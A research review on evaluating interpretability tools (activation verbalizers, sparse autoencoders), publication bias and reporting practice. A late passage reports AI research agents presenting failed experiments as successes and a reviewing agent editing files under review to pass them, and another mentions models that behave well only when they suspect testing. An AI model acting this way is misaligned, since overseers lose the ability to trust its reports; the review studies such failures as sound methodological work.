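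Karvonen and colleagues later examined four other cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without the cause, and asked for five explanations. In every case, the NLA's explanation was among the first three in at least 6 of 10 attempts. One cause, that a model plans its rhymes ahead, had appeared in earlier research that the models might have known, and the descriptions came from people who knew the answers. Even so, text-only guesses would have led an investigator to the NLA's explanation in most of these attempts, so the cases are weak evidence that NLAs generate ideas nobody would otherwise have had.

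### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

An auditor who already has several possible explanations needs to know which is right. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help with such predictions. Let Acc be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information it has. Then

0 ≤ Acc(with the tool) − Acc(without it) ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information, in natural units (nats), that the tool's output adds about the answer beyond what the predictor already has. If an oracle only restates text that the predictor can read, I is zero and so is the possible gain. The limit is loose otherwise, since a gain of 5 points requires only 0.005 nats. It also describes a perfect predictor. A real agent can benefit from a restatement that draws its attention to the right passage, or be misled by a false one.

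They tested no verbalizers, but their results suggest that reading activations may not be enough, because it can show what a model represents without showing what drives its decision. On the 240 models trained to give no reasons, an agent that saw only ten decisions predicted 75.0% of the rest correctly. It predicted 74.6% with the logit lens, 74.9% with an SAE, and 73.3% with a circuit-tracing tool. An unpaired interval for each difference is about ±4 points, so these results are unresolved at a 3-point margin. Relevance patching gained 4.7 ± 3.7 points. Its scores depended strongly on whether an input belonged to the model's hidden rule, whereas the logit lens scores depended mostly on which input it was.

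Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with verbalizers on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on mostly real user prompts, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A predictor then reads the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is "yes" if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved by at most 15. The researchers left out cases in between.

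The Gemma test set has 1,294 such claims. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was the predictor and could query a tool up to five times per claim. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 (AUC) | GPT-5.5 (AUC) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
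| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

For Opus, the team reports that every 95% interval for the difference from the transcript-only score includes zero, but it doesn't print the intervals. It does give a paired interval of −0.021 to +0.020 for another pair of predictors on about 1,500 claims. The intervals for the tools are probably about as wide or narrower, because the same model made both sets of predictions. If so, the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.02. Related claims can come from the same investigation, which would widen the intervals somewhat. Nobody set an equivalence margin beforehand, but this is much stronger evidence of a tie than a test on 20 prompts could provide.

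With Gemini as the predictor, the NLA and the SAE made the results significantly worse. There were no significant losses with Opus, so a paper that tested only Opus would have missed both.

The tools also did not help with a second target model (1,497 claims), with all 4,433 Gemma claims before quality filtering, with different numbers of tool calls, or when the target model wrote out its reasoning. In that last case, the transcript-only AUC was 0.87, which might have left little room for improvement, so the researchers looked separately at 933 claims on which the predictor had been unsure. The baseline fell to 0.78 on these claims, and the tools still did not help. The researchers had no obvious reason to want this outcome, since Karvonen was also the lead author of the original oracle paper and his three co-authors had worked on NLAs.

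Even the tie with Opus includes a gain and a loss. The NLA made Opus more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor looking for real causes would have missed more of them with the NLA than without it.

The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A grader found a description that stated the cause for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of the edits that had no effect. Using these clues with the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001 over the transcript alone.

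The NLA misled the predictor in some cases and helped it in others. In one case, a model was asked about streamers' goals and looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. In another case, the NLA showed that a model was repeating a memorised explanation of a piece of code regardless of the surrounding text, and the predictor corrected its answer.

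### Whether this test understates the tools

In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the CHIVE researchers give several reasons why verbalizers might be more useful in practice than in their test. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and a model may represent what it is doing more clearly when it writes code to fool a grader. Investigators also tend to act on unusually specific or surprising descriptions, which may be more informative than the average one. And they often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was hiding something, rather than what it would have done with another prompt.

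A more basic limitation is that the test covers only causes that can be checked by editing the prompt. In a comment below the post, a co-author, apparently Samuel Marks, calls the test fair but not the strongest case for interpretability. He expects interpretability to help more where prompt experiments are hard to arrange. One example is a model that avoids causing serious harm only because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. To check this from behaviour alone, investigators would have to give the model a realistic opportunity to cause serious harm.

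The test also excluded tools that change activations, because an intervention could come close to running the edit itself. The remaining tools may have failed because activations don't contain the causal link, or because current verbalizers don't report it. The results are consistent with both explanations. If the verbalizers are the problem, training on CHIVE's own data might help.

These are good reasons not to extend the result to every use of a verbalizer, but they aren't evidence that verbalizers help in the harder cases. The researchers also note that statements about belief often imply a prediction. Saying that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it not thought so, and the tools didn't help with claims of that kind. The researchers advise treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them with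 an intervention. Most of the case studies in the reports that accompany new models also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript. Adding one would take fairly little work and would show which conclusions came from the activations.

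## Publishing negative results

When a team tests a new interpretability method, finds no advantage over a simple probe, and moves on to another project, readers never learn of the attempt. The team has done nothing dishonest, but if many teams do the same and only the successful ones write papers, the published results are a biased sample of what the field has tried. Statisticians call this publication bias. It resembles choosing the best tasks within one paper, except that it results from many teams' separate decisions, so no single team can correct it.

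### How unpublished failures distort a literature

Suppose 20 teams each test a method that is no better than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of a false win. The chance that at least one team gets a false win is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If 20 teams independently test a method that is exactly as good as the baseline, and each uses a two-sided 95% interval, each team has a 2.5% chance of a false win and a 2.5% chance of a false loss. The chance that at least one team gets a false win is about 40%. If only that team publishes, the literature contains one success and no failures. Even if the paper's statistics are correct, readers cannot tell from them that 19 other teams tried the method.

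Suppose teams test 100 new methods, ten of which really beat the baseline, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage and a 5% chance of reporting a false one. On average, eight real advantages and 4.5 false ones are published, so 36% of the published wins are false. If the tests are small and detect a real advantage only 30% of the time, the share rises to 60%.

Publication bias also exaggerates the size of real effects. Take a task from the six-task table with a paired standard error of 2.7 points. The new method wins only if its measured lead exceeds 1.96 × 2.7 ≈ 5.3 points. If its true lead is 2 points, every published win overstates that lead by a factor of more than 2.5. In general, if the true lead is δ and only wins appear in print, then

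average published lead = δ + SE · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = 1.96 − δ/SE

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z.

| True lead (points) | Chance of a win | Average published lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 11% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 46% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 96% | 10.2 |

The published lead is almost the same whether the method is useless or five points better. A second team that repeats the test on new items will find the true lead on average, so the lead appears to shrink. It shrinks most when the original test was weak and hardly at all when it was strong. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, the average effect was about half its original size.

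Nobody can make the same calculation for interpretability, because nobody knows how many attempts went unpublished. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of two SAE failures and could list only three promising applications, each of which examined a single example.

### How known negative results reached readers

The SAE probing study began as a two-week project in the MATS training programme. Kantamneni and Engels posted the results on a forum under the title "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" Across more than 60 datasets and various training set sizes, their SAE probe beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. They used the test scores to choose both the best baseline on each dataset and the SAE for the main experiments. In a footnote, they criticised an earlier positive result from Anthropic for using one dataset and reporting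 no margins of error.

They later expanded the project to 113 datasets, strengthened the baselines and reached the opposite conclusion. They changed the post's title and wrote in a correction at the top that SAE probes are not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. The original conclusion, that the probes are a useful addition, is still at the bottom. Leaving it there keeps the record honest, but someone who finds the post through a search, or reads only the end, could cite it for the wrong result.

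The expanded study appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2025. Publishing there gave it formal review, public code and room for detailed appendices. The paper mentions only briefly that early conclusions in favour of SAEs did not hold up. A second forum post explains this more fully, so readers need both documents to get the evidence and the history of the false starts.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their harmful-intent experiment as informal notes, which they did not consider a good fit for a paper. The format let them include details a conference paper might have left out, such as several ways of retraining SAEs that made no measurable difference, and their reasons for giving SAE research a lower priority. But nobody outside the team had to approve the notes before publication. Two "TODO" placeholders remain where links or references should be, and the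 main table gives the linear probe's score on unfamiliar requests as "0.999.." with no interval.

The notes nevertheless got plenty of attention. The forum's moderators promoted them, praising the negative results and the careful account of how far those results had changed the team's views. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga calls the notes the apparent turning point for SAEs. The post also shows how a negative result can be exaggerated when others report it. agarriga writes that the team stopped working on SAEs and switched to probes, whereas Smith and colleagues wrote that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs. They planned to explore other directions instead, including comparing models before and after training and interpreting models that reason in writing.

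*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the main critique of activation oracles, also began as a forum post and later became an ICML 2026 workshop paper. The post gives example answers, failed controls and sample sizes, including one test with only 20 prompts. The conference abstract reports the same results as "at or near chance", without numbers. It also leaves out the researchers' admission that they may have evaluated the oracles wrongly or used them for the wrong things, but it states more clearly which controls future studies should run.

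Publishing on a forum first brought quick responses. A commenter who had worked on an earlier critique of verbalizers pointed out that their team had already tested two of the same problems rigorously. Bauer and colleagues then set out to fix the faults the post had described. The earlier critique, by Li and colleagues, took longer to publish. They posted a preprint in September 2025, revised it three times, and by May 2026 listed it as an ICML 2026 paper. Karvonen and colleagues presented the original oracle paper as a poster at the same conference, so the programme included both the method and a critique of its family.

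A team can also report a failure inside a paper about something else. The ICML abstract by Bauer and colleagues includes preliminary negative results alongside the improvements to their oracles. This takes little extra work, but readers may overlook the failure. Text-only tools did best in *AuditBench*, and a commenter on its forum announcement called the findings a big negative update on interpretability tools and noted that the paper's discussion did not mention this.

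### What a negative result owes its readers

Failures can also happen by chance. If 20 teams test a method that works, and each has an 80% chance of detecting its advantage, about four will miss it, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will. A journal or forum that favoured surprising failures could therefore make a good method look bad.

The first requirement is enough data to detect an advantage that would matter. The oracle critique's sycophancy test was too small. Even if the oracle had been as good as the probe, the test would have distinguished it from guessing only about half the time. Kantamneni and colleagues had at least 100 test examples for every dataset and 1,945 on average.

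A negative result also needs a positive control, a case where success is possible and the same procedure detects it. Without one, a failure may only mean that the software had a bug or that the information was missing. In DeepMind's experiment, the linear probe was the control. Its nearly perfect score showed that the activations contained information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues then trained another linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On unfamiliar requests, its AUC was lower than the first probe's by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with SAEs retrained on chat data. The SAEs had therefore discarded some of the relevant information, which confirms the failure and helps explain it.

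The arithmetic test in the oracle critique lacks such a control. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number the target model was about to write, and it kept answering "10" or "12". But they compared its answers with the true answers to long calculations, such as −8,369, which the target model may have been unable to work out without writing out the steps, so the number may never have been in the activations. The oracle also failed on 1 + 1, which the model surely could answer, so the negative result is probably right for easy sums. For the harder ones, a probe trained to recover the model's actual answer would have shown what the oracle could have found. The researchers also warn that they did not check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's possible answers.

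Vague answers make it hard to show that a method has failed. Jakkli and colleagues used a language model to grade the oracle's responses at 77 points in the target model's reasoning, and it classed 49.4% as vague or generic. "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any mathematics problem, so whether it counts as a success depends on how strict the grader is. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove them wrong. Researchers can meet this standard by writing down what would count as wrong before they see any answers.

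The researchers should also try hard to make the method work. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs did poorly because the training data contained no replies from the chat model. They retrained SAEs from scratch on chat data, fine-tuned existing ones, reset some of the features, and added the probe's prompts to the training data. Their best SAEs still closed only about half the gap between a single feature and the linear probe. Jakkli and colleagues tried several layers, token positions and questions, but they trained no oracles of their own. They can therefore conclude that the released oracles were hard to use, but not that better training would fail. The best test of effort would be to ask the method's developers for their preferred settings before the experiment starts.

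Finally, the claim should stay within the setting tested. The word "current" in the oracle critique's title limits its claim appropriately. Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as "a single rigorously evaluated datapoint", but the same conclusion says that it reveals fundamental limitations in current SAE methods, which is a broad claim to base on one kind of task. Even closely related models can differ in ways that matter for such claims. Trott found that attention heads (small components of a language model) that focus on the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training across random seeds and four model sizes, but their positions in the network varied considerably more. A method's failure at layer 20 of one model is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform at layer 20 of another.

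### Whether negative results should redirect research

When Smith and colleagues changed direction, they gave more weight to similar failures elsewhere and the shortage of successes than to any one experiment. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simple methods. They concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, because investment on that scale made sense only if SAEs were going to transform interpretability.

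Publication bias makes this argument stronger. Researchers had put years of work into SAEs and had strong reason to publish any convincing success, so a shortage of published successes is more informative than a shortage of published failures would be. In their second post, Kantamneni and Engels say that successful applications are needed to justify more work on SAEs in their current form, though they add that many scientific advances took years to become useful.

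Smith and colleagues also give good reasons for caution. They found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much a success or failure on one task should change their minds, because a success may be cherry-picked and a failure may come from a task that does not suit the method. They considered several explanations for their result. Even a perfect SAE might have struggled, as Marks also suggested. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Or they may have represented misleading patterns in the data just as well as the real signal. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and each would call for a different next project.

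Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results concern only one kind of use. They think SAEs may be weak tools for acting on concepts researchers have already named but are especially good for discovering concepts nobody had thought of. This distinction fits the published results, but they drew it after those results were known, so it needs new tests. In a comment below DeepMind's notes, an apparent member of the team agrees that SAEs could help generate hypotheses but says it is unclear whether they do this better than text-only methods, which need no expensive training in advance.

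The comments on *AuditBench* contain a similar disagreement. One commenter agrees that the results reflect badly on today's interpretability tools but warns against generalizing them to every tool that looks inside a model. That seems right, but a laboratory still has to decide how to spend next year's budget. Several failures with strong controls are a good reason for a team with limited staff to move people to other work, but not for the whole field to stop. The field would lose little if a few groups continued, compared with what it would lose by abandoning a method whose faults were fixable. DeepMind's decision followed roughly this logic, and the team named improvements that would lead it to reconsider.

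### Reporting practice, checklists and venues

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reviews interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. They tested it on 30 pieces of research. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten attempting to replicate known findings and ten investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories that people wrote to accompany papers. The results are therefore mostly about the habits of AI research agents and less about published human work.

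The most common failure among the checks for internal consistency was missing statistical significance. The study's text does not give the rate for that check, but if there were five checks, at least 13 of the 30 projects failed it. Consistency checks failed 27.3% of the time on average, which matches 41 failures in five checks on 30 projects. Two other checks failed seven times each and a third failed twice, which leaves 25 failures for the remaining two checks, and the more common of those two must account for at least 13.

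This rate may be somewhat too high. Bai and colleagues ran the reviewer three times and passed a project on a check only if all three runs passed it. If each run wrongly failed a sound project 10% of the time, independently of the others, the combined rule would fail it 27% of the time. The system agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of judgements, but those reviewers were three of the study's authors, and each project had only one human reviewer.

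Some of the agents reported failures as successes instead of leaving them unpublished. One tried to replicate a known circuit in a language model and reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A third calculated its main score on the first 20 examples without saying so. As AI agents do more research, they could report false successes faster than people can check them. In early runs, the reviewing agent also sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass.

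Conference checklists cover some of these problems. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to state whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance, and which source of variation the error bars cover. Authors may answer no if they give a reason, such as the compute needed for more runs. On the checklist for ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to many language-processing conferences, authors state whether a reported figure is a maximum, a mean or the result of a single run. These questions make omissions easier to notice, but an author can truthfully answer yes by reporting error bars over training seeds, which don't measure variation across tasks.

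Some venues seek out negative results. In 2025, the workshop series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* met at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* held its sixth workshop at NAACL, a language-processing conference. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. It does not require a method to beat its rivals. ICML published the SAE probing study in 2025 and listed a critique of verbalizers in 2026, neither in a special track, so a well-designed negative result can reach a major conference. Small failed experiments, which may be the most common negative results, have a better chance at a workshop or on a forum.

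### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the experiment begins, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Pre-registration alone does not guarantee publication. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference.

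Registered reports would suit exploratory interpretability work badly. Kantamneni and colleagues developed their attention-pooled baseline after SAE probes had begun to look good on whole texts. A plan written before then might have specified only the weaker baseline, and the journal would have been committed to publishing a misleading improvement. Authors can add analyses if they label them as unplanned, but the planned comparison is usually the main result reported. Review of the plan could also take months, longer than many probing experiments, and a new version of the tool may appear in the meantime.

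Registration would be better used for the second stage of a project. Kantamneni and Engels could have treated their two-week sprint as exploration, then submitted a plan for the larger study with fixed datasets, baselines and selection rules. Reviewers might have asked for a stronger baseline at that point, when adding one would have been easy and nobody knew which method it would favour. Audits of models with planted behaviours would also suit registration, because the models, the grading rules and the text-only baseline can be ready before anyone runs the new tool. NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021 tried a version of this process, with reviewers judging proposals before the authors ran their experiments.
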